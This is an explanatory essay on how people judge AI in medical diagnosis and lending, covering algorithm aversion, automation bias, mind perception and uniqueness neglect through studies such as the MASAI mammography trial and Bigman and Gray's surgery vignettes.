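# How people misjudge AI in medical diagnosis and credit decisions: resistance, blame and human oversight

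## When a judgment about AI counts as a mistake

Hospitals and lenders use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide whether a person has a disease or can borrow money. In many experiments by psychologists, economists and legal scholars, people judge a diagnosis or a loan refusal differently once they learn that a machine made it, even when the decision and its result are the same. Some want a doctor or a loan officer to take over. Others follow a machine's advice more readily than a colleague's, or feel less anger at a machine than at a person who did the same wrong. Researchers often call these reactions biases, which implies that people are making a mistake. Whether they are depends on how well the machines perform, exactly what the researchers asked, and whether a human can contribute something to the decision that a machine cannot.

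### What the systems do

A diagnostic system takes in medical data, often an image, and flags a suspicious finding, names a likely disease or scores how likely a disease is. Developers train it on past cases with known outcomes. In breast screening, for instance, the software gives each mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) a risk score and marks suspicious spots.

A credit model uses an applicant's data, such as past repayments, current debts and sometimes bank transactions, to estimate the chance that she will fail to repay. The lender sets a cut-off for approving loans. If the cut-off is 3%, an applicant with an estimated risk of 2.9% gets the loan and one with 3.1% does not. The decision therefore depends on the lender's choice of cut-off as well as the model's estimate. Many lenders also use the estimate to set the interest rate.

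Some of these systems give advice and others make decisions. The American Medical Association (AMA) classifies medical AI as assistive, augmentative or autonomous in *CPT Appendix S*. Its editorial panel accepted revised definitions in May 2026. An earlier version, the AMA's *Artificial Intelligence Taxonomy for Medical Services and Procedures*, divided autonomous systems into three levels by what the doctor has to do. At the lowest level, the system reaches a conclusion, but a doctor must act before anything happens. At the second level, the system starts the next step itself and gives the doctor a chance to override it. At the highest level, the system starts managing the patient's care, and a doctor who disagrees must step in without being prompted.

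Systems that make decisions themselves are already common in consumer lending. Upstart, a US company whose AI models serve more than 100 banks and credit unions, says that over 90% of its loans are fully automated.

### How well they perform

Resistance to a machine costs nothing if the machine is bad. On the medical side the best recent evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that assigned 105,934 women at random to one of two ways of reading mammograms. In the ordinary way, two radiologists read each image. In the other, software scored the images, sent the low-risk ones to a single radiologist and the rest to two, and marked suspicious findings for them. (So the software advised on what was in the image but decided how many people would look at it.)

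The trial's main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next round. Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, report 1.55 per thousand women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers set out to show that the rate with AI was no more than 20% higher, and they did. They did not show that it was lower, because the interval includes 1, which would mean no difference. Lund University's announcement, *AI support in breast cancer screening*, leads with fewer missed cancers (82 interval cancers against 93), which is correct as a count but a firmer claim than the statistics support.

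The evidence is better for the gain in sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, which was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Specificity, the share of healthy women who get a clear result, was 98.5% in both groups. Lund University also reports a 29% rise in detected cancers and a 44% fall in radiologists' reading work. On these figures, a woman who insisted on two human readers and no software would get screening that was nearly seven percentage points less sensitive, with no fewer false alarms.

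A radiologist read every image in both groups, so MASAI compares doctors who have software with doctors who do not, and it doesn't support using a machine alone. Its first author, Jessie Gommers, said the study does not support replacing health-care staff (The Straits Times, *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds*). The same article notes that the trial was limited to one country, one type of mammography machine and one AI system, and that most of the radiologists were experienced. An English programme covering nearly 700,000 women over three years (CNA, *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*, 2026) should show whether the result holds elsewhere.

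Zhao and Cochran (2025), in *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem*, built a series of models on US credit records and checked their predictions against whether borrowers defaulted on accounts opened in 2018 and 2019. They compared logistic regression, the traditional method, with a machine-learning method that adds up the results of many small decision trees. They scored both by the AUC, which is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). Machine learning raised the AUC from 0.865 to 0.883. At a 3% cut-off, this small increase raised approvals from 65.2% of applicants to 67.7% and cut approvals of people who later defaulted by at least 9%. At looser cut-offs, the gain in approvals shrank or turned negative. Two banks, JP Morgan Chase and Capital One, supported the publication, and the sample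 leans towards people with good credit and higher incomes.

Zhao and Cochran compare a newer formula with an older one, but this section concerns reactions to a machine in place of a person. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) compared machine and human underwriting of car loans in a randomised experiment, which covered 140,000 applications in the 2020 working paper. Algorithmic underwriting brought 10.2% higher profits per loan and 6.8% lower default rates than human underwriting. The two did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but the human underwriters fell behind as loans became riskier and more complex. The higher profits went to the lender, and the machine's loans also carried higher interest rates, so a borrower could be wary of the machine without misreading the evidence. Human judgment may also still add something to a machine's assessment. Costello,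 Down and Mehta (2019) randomly gave half of a large group of lenders a slider to adjust a machine-made credit score, and the results favoured the lenders who had it.

An average can also hide errors about particular groups. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) audited 79,251 personal loans from a US online platform that approves and prices loans without human involvement. If a lender prices risk correctly, loans to every group should earn about the same. Loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7% a year, against 8.3% to 8.8% for White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers, and loans to women earned 9.1%, against 8.3% for men. Coots and colleagues attribute the gaps at least partly to the risk model, which underestimated the risk of Black borrowers and overestimated that of women, so Black borrowers paid less than their risk warranted and women paid more.

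The lender withheld its risk score, so the researchers rebuilt the model from the same input data. They inferred race and gender from names and similar clues. Adding race and gender to the rebuilt model eliminated the group errors but raised the AUC only from 0.665 to 0.667. A lender that tracked only overall accuracy would hardly have noticed the problem. It also could not have fixed the problem this way, because US fair-lending law forbids using race and gender in lending decisions.

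### Aversion, appreciation and automation bias

Researchers have three terms for ways people can misjudge machines. *Algorithm aversion* means relying on or approving of an algorithm less than its performance warrants. *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* (Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff, 2023) describes an example from a German survey. Respondents thought that human experts who predict credit default or repeat offending get 20% to 30% of cases wrong, yet they required machines to stay below 10%. A model with a 15% error rate would not meet that requirement, even though it would make fewer errors than the respondents expected from experts.

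The idea that preferring human judgment to an algorithm's is an error comes from a long series of comparisons in which simple formulas did better than people. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) cite Paul Meehl's 1954 review of 20 forecasting studies and Robyn Dawes's later work on clinical diagnosis and students' success. Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, add a "softer" form, in which people prefer a human in the abstract without clear evidence about who performs better. That preference is much harder to call a mistake, because a patient who knows neither the doctor's record nor the software's isn't ignoring any evidence.

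*Algorithm appreciation* means giving advice more weight because it comes from an algorithm. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found it in head-to-head comparisons, using a measure called weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a loan officer puts an applicant's risk of default at 10%, then receives advice that it is 20%. If she moves to 16% when the advice comes from a model, she gives it a weight of 0.6. If she moves only to 13% when the same advice comes from a colleague, she gives it a weight of 0.3. The difference between the two weights is appreciation. She may be right to give the model's advice more weight if the model has the better record.

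*Automation bias* means following a machine's output when other available evidence shows it to be wrong. For example, a radiologist sees a mass on a mammogram that she would normally follow up, but she sends the woman home because the software gave the image a low score. This is a mistake even if the software is accurate on average, because she could see the evidence against its score.

The same person can show both aversion and automation bias, because aversion concerns a machine's general record, while automation bias concerns a particular case. A doctor may refuse to let a system diagnose her, yet accept its output for a patient without checking it on a busy afternoon.

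### Two identical refusals

Two people with the same income, debts and repayment history apply for the same loan. A loan officer refuses one and a credit model refuses the other. Both applicants get the same letter, and both would have repaid. This is a *matched comparison*, an experiment in which the decision and outcome are identical and only the decider, human or machine, differs. If people judge the two refusals differently, either some difference between the officer and the model is relevant to the question they are answering, or their judgment is biased.

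The second conclusion does not follow simply because the two versions of the case were designed to match, since they may still differ in whether anyone can answer for the decision. An applicant can ask a loan officer for her reasons, the officer can reconsider, and the bank can discipline her. A model cannot answer for a decision in this way. (People may also hold that a decider must have a mind, able to think and feel, which is a different claim.) This objection is sound where using a model leaves nobody to answer for the decision, but that depends on how the lender organises its work. A bank can name a manager who answers for the model and reopens cases, as some laws on human review require, and an officer who reads a score off a screen may have no reasons of her own to give. If both versions of the case state that the same manager will hear an appeal, most of this difference disappears.

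A faulty rule also affects every case it is applied to. The platform that Coots and colleagues audited priced tens of thousands of loans by one method, so a single error about women's risk affected all of them. A loan officer who made the same error would affect only the applicants she assessed. I have no good reply to this as an objection to letting a model decide on a large scale. It is a weaker reason to judge one particular refusal more harshly, because the applicant's loss is the same whether or not anyone else shares it. Repetition also has an advantage, because auditors can find and measure an error that recurs in the same form across many records.

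The third objection is that somemay simply prefer to deal with a person. A patient who knows that the software is slightly more accurate but would still rather hear bad news from a doctor has made no error, because a preference is neither true nor false. Such a preference is hard to tell from a false belief. *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) formally separates aversion due to beliefs about ability from aversion due to disliking the choice of an algorithm as such. Antoniou found no aversion in an experiment that asked people to evaluate answers to economic questions.

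Morewedge (2022), in *Preference for human, not algorithm aversion*, agrees that people sometimes favour humans even when this leaves them worse off. He attributes this to a biased evaluation of oneself and other humans, which he argues appears when a person's identity is threatened and the standards of judgment are vague. If he is right, some of what looks like a harmless preference for human contact comes from overrating humans, and the objection that such a preference is not a mistake applies to fewer people than it seems to.

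Boston University's *Can the Bias in Algorithms Help Us See Our Own?* describes a set of experiments that comes close to removing all three objections. Participants rated Lyft drivers and Airbnb hosts, and the researchers then showed some of them their own ratings labeled as an algorithm's. Participants were more likely to see bias in those ratings than in ratings they knew to be theirs. Because the ratings came from the same person, a real difference in quality cannot explain the gap. But the same thing happened when the ratings were labeled as another person's, so the gap mainly reflects blindness to one's own bias and is only partly a reaction to machines. *People see more of their biases in algorithms* supports this interpretation, reporting that the participants most prone to that blindness were the most likely to see more bias in the algorithm than in themselves.

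### What the studies ask

The three objections apply to different questions. Accountability matters when people judge whether a lender may let a model make a decision, because someone may need to answer for it, but it doesn't affect whether a refusal was correct. When a study finds that people judge humans and machines differently, the interpretation therefore depends on which judgment it measured.

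| Judgment | The question in plain words | What could justify a different answer for a machine |
|---|---|---|
| Permissibility | May a hospital or lender let this decider decide? | Nobody answers for it, or its faults spread further |
| Trust | Will it get the case right? | Its accuracy, overall and for people like this one |
| Willingness to use | Would you choose it for yourself? | Accuracy, cost, and a taste for human contact |
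| Blame | Who did wrong, and how badly? | Who could have known better and acted otherwise |
| Legal liability | Who must pay or face a penalty? | What the law provides |
| Outrage | How angry are you? | Whether anyone acted from malice or contempt |

Trust in an AI model, willingness to use it, and approval of how institutions use it can differ within one person. An applicant might trust a model more than she trusts a loan officer and choose it for her own application, but still think that no bank should let it refuse people without appeal. Bonnefon and colleagues note that anger at a machine may seem irrational, since anger and punishment mean nothing to it, yet people do report blaming machines. These people may be confused, or they may mean that somebody behind the machine should answer for the harm. Researchers can't tell which from a rating scale.

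### What vignette experiments can show

Much of the evidence on these judgments comes from vignette experiments, in which participants judge a short written case whose details the researchers vary at random. For example, researchers might randomly assign half the participants to read that "a doctor" missed a tumour and the other half to read that "an AI system" missed it. Because the assignment is random, a difference between the two groups' average answers comes from the change in wording.

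How to interpret a judgment about AI depends on the details of the study. *From Assistance to Autonomy* (Dina, Tent and colleagues, 2026) is a protocol for a study that has yet to report results. The researchers plan to show Romanian adults four descriptions of facial surgery, with AI doing progressively more of the planning. They will ask separately about acceptability, trust, perceived risk and responsibility, and will let participants divide responsibility among the surgeon, the hospital, the developer and unavoidable medical uncertainty. They will rotate the order of the descriptions because, if everyone read them in order of increasing autonomy, acceptance could fall through fatigue or comparison with the previous case. They will also check how sophisticated each system seemed, since a more autonomous system sounds more technically advanced and participants might react to that instead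 of its autonomy.

Participants also fill in details that a short text leaves out. If they read only that "an AI" refused a loan, one may imagine a crude program with no right of appeal, and another a system that outperforms most loan officers. Participants can therefore picture different cases even when the human and AI versions have matching wording, and a harsher judgment of the AI could be a sensible response to imagining a worse system. Researchers can reduce this problem by stating error rates and rights of appeal in both versions. If they do not, a difference between judgments of the human and the AI is weak evidence of bias.

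People's responses to hypothetical cases may not match how they would act in real ones. Someone who rates a made-up loan refusal on a seven-point scale does not need the money, and rating blame is very different from reaching a jury verdict. Trials in real clinics do not necessarily solve this problem. The women in MASAI had the same examination with or without AI, so the trial could measure how well the images were read but not how a patient behaves once she knows that software helped to read hers.

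## The view that a decider must be able to feel

Even if a bank names a manager who is responsible for its credit model, an applicant may still object that the model feels nothing. She may think that anyone who refuses people loans should at least be able to feel bad about it. Changing how the lender organises its work does not answer this objection, because the objection is about what the decider is.

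Psychologists study such objections through *mind perception*, which is how far people see a being as able to think and to feel. The standard account goes back to a 2007 survey in which Gray, Gray and Wegner asked people about the mental abilities of 13 beings, including a baby, a robot and God. The answers varied along two dimensions. *Agency* is the capacity to think, plan, remember and control oneself. *Experience* is the capacity to feel, for example, pain, joy, fear or hunger. According to the summary in *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026), people see a typical human as high on both, a dog as high on experience but low on agency, and a robot as moderate on agency but low on experience.

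More capable AI has not changed this much. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) had 975 US adults rate 14 AI systems and 12 other things on scales from 0 to 100. An adult human averaged 94 for agency and 97 for experience. The highest agency rating for an AI was 39, for Cicero, a Meta program that plays the strategy game Diplomacy. The highest experience rating for an AI was 17, for a robot puppy, and ChatGPT's did not differ significantly from a rock's. The study did not include credit models or software for reading scans. These systems lack the puppy's lifelike looks and social purpose, so people would probably rate them close to the rock for experience too.

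Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray suspected that a machine's lack of feeling matters both to how people may treat it and to what they may let it do. Psychologists usually link experience to protection and agency to responsibility, since people protect beings that can suffer and blame beings that can plan. On that view, a lack of feeling matters only to how people may treat the machine. Bigman and Gray point to Hume, who thought moral judgment needs sentiment as well as reason, and to psychologists who treat empathy, or feeling pain on another's behalf, as central to it. If people believe that a decider understands harm partly by feeling it, they will think a machine doesn't understand what is at stake, however well it calculates.

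### A computer chooses surgery

Bigman and Gray (2018) tested the idea in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, a set of nine studies with online participants from the United States and Canada. In the third study, participants read about a child called Jason whose spinal cord was damaged when a car hit him. He was stable but would probably be paralysed for life. A new operation could repair the damage but had a 5% chance of killing him. There was little time, and nobody could reach his parents. Half the participants read that a doctor, Dr. Jones, decided to operate, and half read that a computer system called HealthComp made that decision. Jason died in both versions.

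Participants then rated their agreement that it was appropriate for this decider to make such decisions, that it should be the one to make them, and that it should be forbidden from making them (reverse-scored). The permissibility score is the average of the three ratings, from 1 to 5. The doctor scored 2.81 and the computer 1.91, a gap of 0.79 standard deviations, which is close to what psychologists conventionally call large. Both scores are below the middle of the scale, so on average participants did not favor either one making the decision.

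A bad outcome can turn people against whoever caused it, so in the sixth study Jason lives and regains control of his body. The doctor scored 3.43 and the computer 2.71 (d = 0.62). The computer that cured the child scored about the same as the doctor whose patient died. The gaps were wider outside medicine, at 1.60 standard deviations for life-and-death driving decisions and 1.61 for parole.

### What the ratings of minds explain

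Bigman and Gray also asked to what extent each decider could think, plan and communicate (agency) and feel pain, happiness and fear (experience). When Jason died, the doctor averaged 4.10 for agency and the computer 2.31. The gap in experience was wider, with 3.96 for the doctor and 1.12 for the computer.

The researchers then ran a *mediation analysis*, which splits a difference between two groups into a part that runs through some measured factor and a remainder. To find the part of the permissibility gap that runs through perceived mind, the method multiplies how much lower participants rated the computer's mind by how much permissibility rises with each extra point of perceived mind among people who read about the same decider. An extra point of either agency (thinking) or experience (feeling) went with roughly a quarter of a point more permissibility. The computer's lower agency thus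 accounts for about 0.46 points of the gap and its lower experience for about 0.74. Together these exceed the whole gap of 0.90, and the remainder did not differ significantly from zero. Experience accounts for more of the gap than agency only because the computer fell further short on it. (Bigman and Gray coded the deciders as 1 and −1, so their published coefficients are half the size of the figures given here.)

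One weakness of this result is that the researchers practically suggested the objection to participants in the third study, by telling them that the computer was "totally lacking in emotional compassion" while the doctor had a great capacity for it. The researchers checked whether this mattered with a military story in which a missile strike misses a terrorist and kills four children. With the lines about compassion, a computer scored 1.69 for permissibility and a colonel 2.97. Without them, the scores were 1.65 and 2.77, so the gap did not depend on those lines. Agency and experience still accounted for part of it.

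The medical evidence for this view is weaker. In the version in which Jason recovers, which also left out compassion, only agency accounted for a significant part of the gap, about 0.66 points. The estimate for experience was 0.36, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.24 to 0.94, which is compatible with no role for feeling. Bigman and Gray changed the outcome and the wording together, so it is unclear which change weakened the link with experience.

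Mediation does not prove cause, because the researchers randomly assigned the decider but not the participants' views of its mind. Someone who has just said that a computer must not decide may rate it low for thinking in order to be consistent, and a general distrust of technology could lower both ratings. Almost everyone also gave the computer the lowest possible score for experience, so the estimated link between feeling and permissibility comes mostly from differences in how much participants thought the doctor could feel. The analysis assumes that the same link holds for a machine that feels nothing.

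Bigman and Gray also moved one medical study, whose results they call somewhat ambiguous, to the supplementary material. Their summary says that people often chose a machine over a human "despite" the savings from choosing the machine, which is puzzling because savings are a reason to choose it. They deserve credit for reporting the study, but leaving it out of the main paper makes the evidence on medical decisions look clearer than it is.

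### Changing the mind instead of measuring it

A better test of cause is to change how much a decider seems to feel and see whether permissibility changes too. In Bigman and Gray's eighth study, participants listened to recordings of HealthComp. One recording used a flat computer voice and described the system as having no emotions, while the other used an expressive voice and described it as having them. The expressive voice raised perceived experience from 1.14 to 1.95, but permissibility rose only from 2.29 to 2.43, a difference that chance could easily produce.

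The test was too weak for this result to count as evidence against the importance of feeling. If each extra point of perceived feeling raises permissibility by a quarter of a point, the expressive voice should have raised it by about 0.2, which was too small for the study to detect reliably. Bigman and Gray suggest another explanation, the *uncanny valley*, which is the unease people feel at machines that seem too human. People might accept a computer more because it claims to have emotions but also find it creepy, which would cancel the gain.

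Changing the description of a human decider worked better. In a further study, the researchers described the colonel as high or low in agency and high or low in feeling. Permissibility was 3.24 when he had strong feelings and 2.76 when he didn't, and the results were similar for high agency (3.27) and low agency (2.71). Because the researchers assigned these descriptions at random, this is real evidence that people want a human decider to have feelings. The finding may not carry over to machines. Feeling nothing is normal for a computer, but an officer who feels nothing about a missile strike sounds callous or disturbed, and people have reason to fear what he might do next.

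For machines, the clearest experiment of this kind points to agency. Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo (2022), in *Why people judge humans differently from machines*, analysed answers from 625 people in the UK. Each read about "Alice", who was either a human or a machine with high or low agency and high or low experience. They then read nine stories, such as one in which Alice swerves to avoid a falling tree and injures a pedestrian, and another in which she consistently gives women smaller pay rises. For each story they rated how wrong, how harmful and how intentional Alice's action was. The researchers used the answers to estimate how people get from harm and intention to wrongness, with all three on a scale from 0 to 1:

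- human: wrongness = 0.161 + 0.204 × harm + 0.372 × intention + 0.226 × harm × intention
- machine with low agency: wrongness = 0.198 + 0.380 × harm + 0.222 × intention
- machine with high agency: wrongness = 0.198 + 0.215 × harm + 0.222 × intention + 0.310 × harm × intention

For a very harmful accident that Alice did not intend at all (harm 1, intention 0), the formulas give a wrongness of 0.37 for a human, 0.58 for a machine with low agency and 0.41 for one with high agency. People judged the low-agency machine by the damage, but made more allowance for the accident when the machine seemed able to plan, much as they did for a human. Describing the machine as able to feel had no effect that held up in both versions of the analysis.

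These ratings concern wrongdoing, not permissibility. Zhang and colleagues also note that Alice acts in every story, which may have drawn attention to agency. Even so, their result agrees with the one from the story in which Jason recovers, where perceived thinking accounted for the gap more clearly than perceived feeling. Some people who say that a computer is too cold to decide may mostly doubt that it understands what it is doing. That doubt is easier to defend, because understanding affects whether a decider can handle an unusual case. Better systems could also resolve that doubt.

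The two dimensions are also hard to change separately. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments with 2,702 participants, who read about an AI that was autonomous (able to govern itself), sentient (able to feel), both or neither. Participants saw more thought as well as more emotion in an AI described as sentient. Describing the AI as sentient also raised its perceived autonomy, and this effect was larger than the effect of describing it as autonomous on its perceived sentience. HealthComp's expressive voice similarly worked partly by raising perceived agency. An experiment that makes a machine seem able to feel may therefore also make it seem more intelligent. Pauketat and colleagues did not ask whether the AI should be allowed to make decisions, though perceived autonomy is a rival explanation for how people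 blame machines.

### Advice and a better record

Most people are willing to have a computer advise the doctor. In their seventh study, Bigman and Gray asked 100 people who should decide about Jason's operation. Only 4 chose HealthComp alone, 32 chose Dr. Jones alone, and 64 chose Dr. Jones with HealthComp's recommendation. These answers fit the view that a decider must be able to feel, but they also fit a wish for someone who can catch the computer's mistakes.

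Their ninth study tested how much a computer's success rate affects whether people let it decide. Seven percent of participants chose the computer when told that it and the doctor each had a 75% success rate. In a separate group, 72% chose the computer when told that it succeeded 95% of the time and the doctor 75%. Most people therefore treat a lack of feeling as a drawback that enough extra accuracy can outweigh. The 28% who stayed with the doctor may hold that only a being with feelings should be allowed to decide, or may not have believed the figures.

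The same figures had little effect when participants saw only one decider. Everyone read that doctors succeed 75% of the time on average, and then rated either a doctor or a computer with a success rate of 75% or 95%. The higher rate had no significant effect on permissibility. A computer with a 95% success rate scored 2.63, lower than the 2.94 for a doctor with a 75% rate, although that difference narrowly missed significance. This doesn't seem to be a considered demand that the decider be able to feel, because the facts were the same as when participants chose between the two directly. People seem to give a success rate its due weight only when they can see what they would lose by ignoring it. A patient whose hospital tells her only that its software is "95% accurate" can't make that comparison.

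Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) found something similar for moral advice in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*. They had GPT-4, a language model from 2023, answer 20 dilemmas from the *New York Times* column The Ethicist in the columnist's style. When 219 people saw only the dilemmas, they preferred advice from an AI in 27% of cases. A second group read the columnist's and GPT-4's answers with their sources and found GPT-4's more useful in 47% of cases. A third group read the same answers without the sources and found GPT-4's more useful in 54% of cases.

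Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that the rise from 27% to 47% partly reflects a change of question, from whose advice people would like to receive to which advice was more useful. The last comparison is cleaner because only the labels differ. Preference for the machine's advice fell by about seven percentage points when people knew its source, so any penalty for being unable to feel accounts for at most those seven points. That is small for a task in which feeling should matter a lot. However, the participants were judging advice, which leaves the decision with a person, and Meincke and colleagues did not test why the label mattered.

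### Does the decision require feeling?

The objection itself can be set out as a short argument:

1. Only a being that can feel may make decisions that seriously affect someone's health or money.
2. Machines cannot feel.
3. Therefore machines may not make such decisions.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. Some people reject the second, that AI cannot feel: Ladak and colleagues cite a US survey in which 10% of people thought ChatGPT was sentient. But Pauketat and colleagues report that experts agree no current AI is sentient, and few people would think a credit model is. The argument therefore depends on the first premise, that a decider must be able to feel. Bigman and Gray studied life-and-death dilemmas and left open whether the aversion they found extends to other decisions, so their results can't show that people believe this premise about ordinary scans and loans, let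 alone that it is true.

The premise is hardest to defend for reading scans, because compassion doesn't change whether a mass on a mammogram is cancer. A defender could say that a radiologist who cares about her patients looks more carefully. That may be true, but it is a claim about accuracy, which researchers can measure without asking who cares, as they did in the MASAI trial. Feeling has a place in deciding how many healthy women to call back for each extra cancer found, because that means weighing fear and needless biopsies against missed disease. People can make that choice when they set the software's threshold, before it reads anyone's scan.

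The decision about Jason is different, because someone has to judge whether paralysis is bad enough to justify a 5% risk of death. A being that has never enjoyed or suffered anything plausibly could not work this out for itself. But Dr. Jones has presumably never been paralysed either, and his own horror of it could mislead him about how Jason would come to see his life. The decision has to be based on the values of Jason and his parents, or the best available estimate of them. A hospital could work out a rule for such emergencies with patients and parents, and let a computer estimate the risk and apply the rule. The values would then come from people who can feel, even though none of them decided about Jason.

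Some will object that whoever risks a child's life should feel how grave that is and be able to grieve if the child dies. This is a demand for respect, and accuracy figures do not refute it. But if the computer succeeds 95% of the time and the doctor 75%, keeping the doctor in charge means 20 more failures in every hundred such decisions. Most parents would probably not accept that many more failures to have a decider who can grieve, especially if a doctor will be there to talk to them whoever decides.

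A lender sets a credit limit by estimating how much an applicant can repay, and feeling does not improve the estimate. Feeling might still lead a loan officer to make an exception for a woman who missed payments while nursing her dying father, but the officer might refuse another applicant with the same history who told his story less well. If missed payments of this kind say little about future repayment, the lender can change the model and help everyone in that position, including those who never get to explain it to an officer. The first premise is therefore false as a condition on every serious decision. It is strongest when a decision depends on how bad an outcome would be for the person who has to live with it, but even then it supports letting people set the values more than keeping machines from deciding.

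### When people prefer a decider without feelings

When sympathy varies from one applicant or patient to the next, that is a reason to want a decider that has none. In *Threat of racial and economic inequality increases preference for algorithm decision-making*, Bigman, Yam and colleagues (2021) tested whether people agree. They ran four studies with 2,819 participants in the United States and Singapore. All four were about triage (deciding which patients get care first) during the COVID-19 pandemic.

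In the first study, 1,060 Black and White Americans imagined being severely short of breath and having to choose between two hospitals that were running low on supplies. A doctor made the triage decisions in one and an algorithm in the other. Participants answered on a scale from 1 (definitely the doctor's hospital) to 5 (definitely the algorithm's). Before choosing, half of them read that African Americans made up 33% of Chicago's population but 72% of its COVID-19 deaths, and that there was some evidence that White doctors under-diagnosed African American patients.

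| | Without the information | With the information |
|---|---|---|
| Black participants | 2.02 | 3.09 |
| White participants | 2.06 | 2.40 |

Without the information, both groups leaned towards the doctor about equally. With it, Black participants moved a full point towards the algorithm, to roughly the middle of the scale, and White participants moved a third of a point. The other studies also found a shift towards the algorithm, including one in Singapore that used differences in income and social position instead of race.

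Bigman and colleagues argue that the "cold impartiality" which usually counts against an algorithm becomes an advantage once people have unequal treatment in mind. This fits the results, but so does a simpler explanation: participants had just read a specific reason to distrust doctors, and those with most to fear from unequal treatment reacted most strongly. That is a sensible response to evidence about doctors' performance, and it need not involve any view about feelings. Participants also said which hospital they would use, not whether a hospital may let an algorithm decide.

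Participants learned that doctors may under-diagnose Black patients but nothing about the record of algorithms, although the paper itself mentions one that systematically under-diagnosed Black people when selecting patients for special treatment. An algorithm trained on records of unequal care can treat patients unequally without feeling anything about them. When an algorithm does discriminate, people tend to be less angry than they would be at a person, an effect called the *algorithmic outrage deficit*. To choose well between the two hospitals, a Black patient would need to know how often each one wrongly sends people like her to the back of the queue, and neither version of the story gave that figure.

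## Why patients resist AI diagnosis: being a special case, and seeming to understand doctors

Patients often turn down medical software without knowing how often it fails people like them. Many assume that it treats everyone alike and will therefore get their own case wrong, however well it does on average. Researchers call this worry *uniqueness neglect*: the concern that a machine will overlook what is particular to one's own case, such as an unusual mix of symptoms or a habit that changes what a test result means. (The name is slightly confusing, because patients expect the neglect from the machine.)

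Someone who thinks a decision-maker must be able to feel will object to a machine whoever the patient is. Uniqueness neglect, by contrast, is a prediction about accuracy in one particular case, so evidence can show it to be right or wrong. According to Boston University's *Comprehending Why Medical AI Is Perceived As A Concern Amongst The Public*, which summarises a talk by the marketing researcher Chiara Longoni, the worry combines people's belief that they differ from others, including in their health, with their belief that care from AI is standardised. A patient needs both beliefs to have this worry. She would have no reason for it if she thought she was typical, or if she thought the software would adapt to her.

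### An offer to diagnose stress

The main evidence comes from Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019), in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*. In their first study, they offered people a diagnosis of their stress. 40% accepted when a human would make the diagnosis, compared with 26% when an equally accurate computer would. The stakes were much lower than for a biopsy, but participants were deciding whether to use a service, which is better evidence of behaviour than rating a hypothetical one. In the second study, people would pay more to replace an AI with a human of similar quality than to replace the human with the AI.

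Resistance was stronger among people who saw themselves as more unique, and a mediation analysis linked it to uniqueness neglect. These results do not prove that uniqueness neglect causes resistance, but the researchers also changed the situation in three further experiments. Resistance disappeared when they described the AI's care as personalised, when participants chose for someone else, and when the AI only supported a doctor who made the decision.

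Each of these three results also has an explanation other than uniqueness neglect. Care described as "personalised" simply sounds better. People may mind less who treats a stranger, for reasons unrelated to how typical the stranger is. Even a patient who thinks she is ordinary might want a doctor in charge, who can catch the software's mistakes and answer for them. The case for uniqueness neglect is that it explains all three results, while each alternative explains only one.

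### How much accuracy makes up for a machine

Longoni and her co-authors also ran three studies in which the AI was sometimes the better provider. Participants compared two providers, X and Y, for skin cancer screening, emergency triage or pacemaker surgery. X was always human, while Y was either another human or a computer. Y's record was the same as X's, slightly better or much better. Participants rated their preference on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant no preference and higher numbers meant they preferred Y. When Y had the better record, they preferred it less strongly if it was a computer. The researchers concluded that people resist medical AI even when they know it performs better.

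Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, objected that this conclusion rests on the wrong comparison, between how much people like a better computer and how much they like a better human. For a patient choosing between a computer and a worse human, the relevant test is whether the average is above 4, because that shows which of the two options people prefer.

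| Service | Computer slightly better than the human | Computer much better than the human |
|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer screening | 4.64 | 5.97 |
| Emergency triage | 4.75 | 5.54 |
| Pacemaker surgery | 5.25 | 5.48 |

All six averages are above 4. So are the lower confidence limits that Pezzo and Beckstead calculated, although the slightly better screening software only just passes, with a limit of 4.07. (They had to assume that the groups were of equal size.)

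The original researchers, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020), replied in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision* that they had never claimed otherwise. They describe people who weigh several attributes and let strengths make up for weaknesses. Being a machine is a weakness, and accuracy or a low price can outweigh it. They conceded that a reader could take the stronger claim from a few of their sentences. That claim has circulated. The Boston University summary of Longoni's talk says people prefer humans to AI "when humans are objectively worse", which the figures in the table contradict.

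A further study in the reply gives a rough idea of how much accuracy people will give up. Participants chose repeatedly among three providers who differed in type (human or robotic), accuracy (81%, 84% or 87%) and price ($20, $40 or $60), and the researchers estimated how much each attribute contributed to the choices. Being robotic counted against a provider by 29.78 points on average, accuracy counted in its favour by 26.54, and price mattered much less. Longoni and colleagues conclude that provider type was the most important attribute, with accuracy a close second. If so, the average participant would have given up about six percentage points of accuracy, the whole range tested, to get a human.

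Participants' preferences for provider type varied widely around that average, with a standard deviation of 52.23, nearly twice the average effect. If those preferences follow a bell curve, more than a quarter of participants preferred the robotic provider when accuracy and price were the same.

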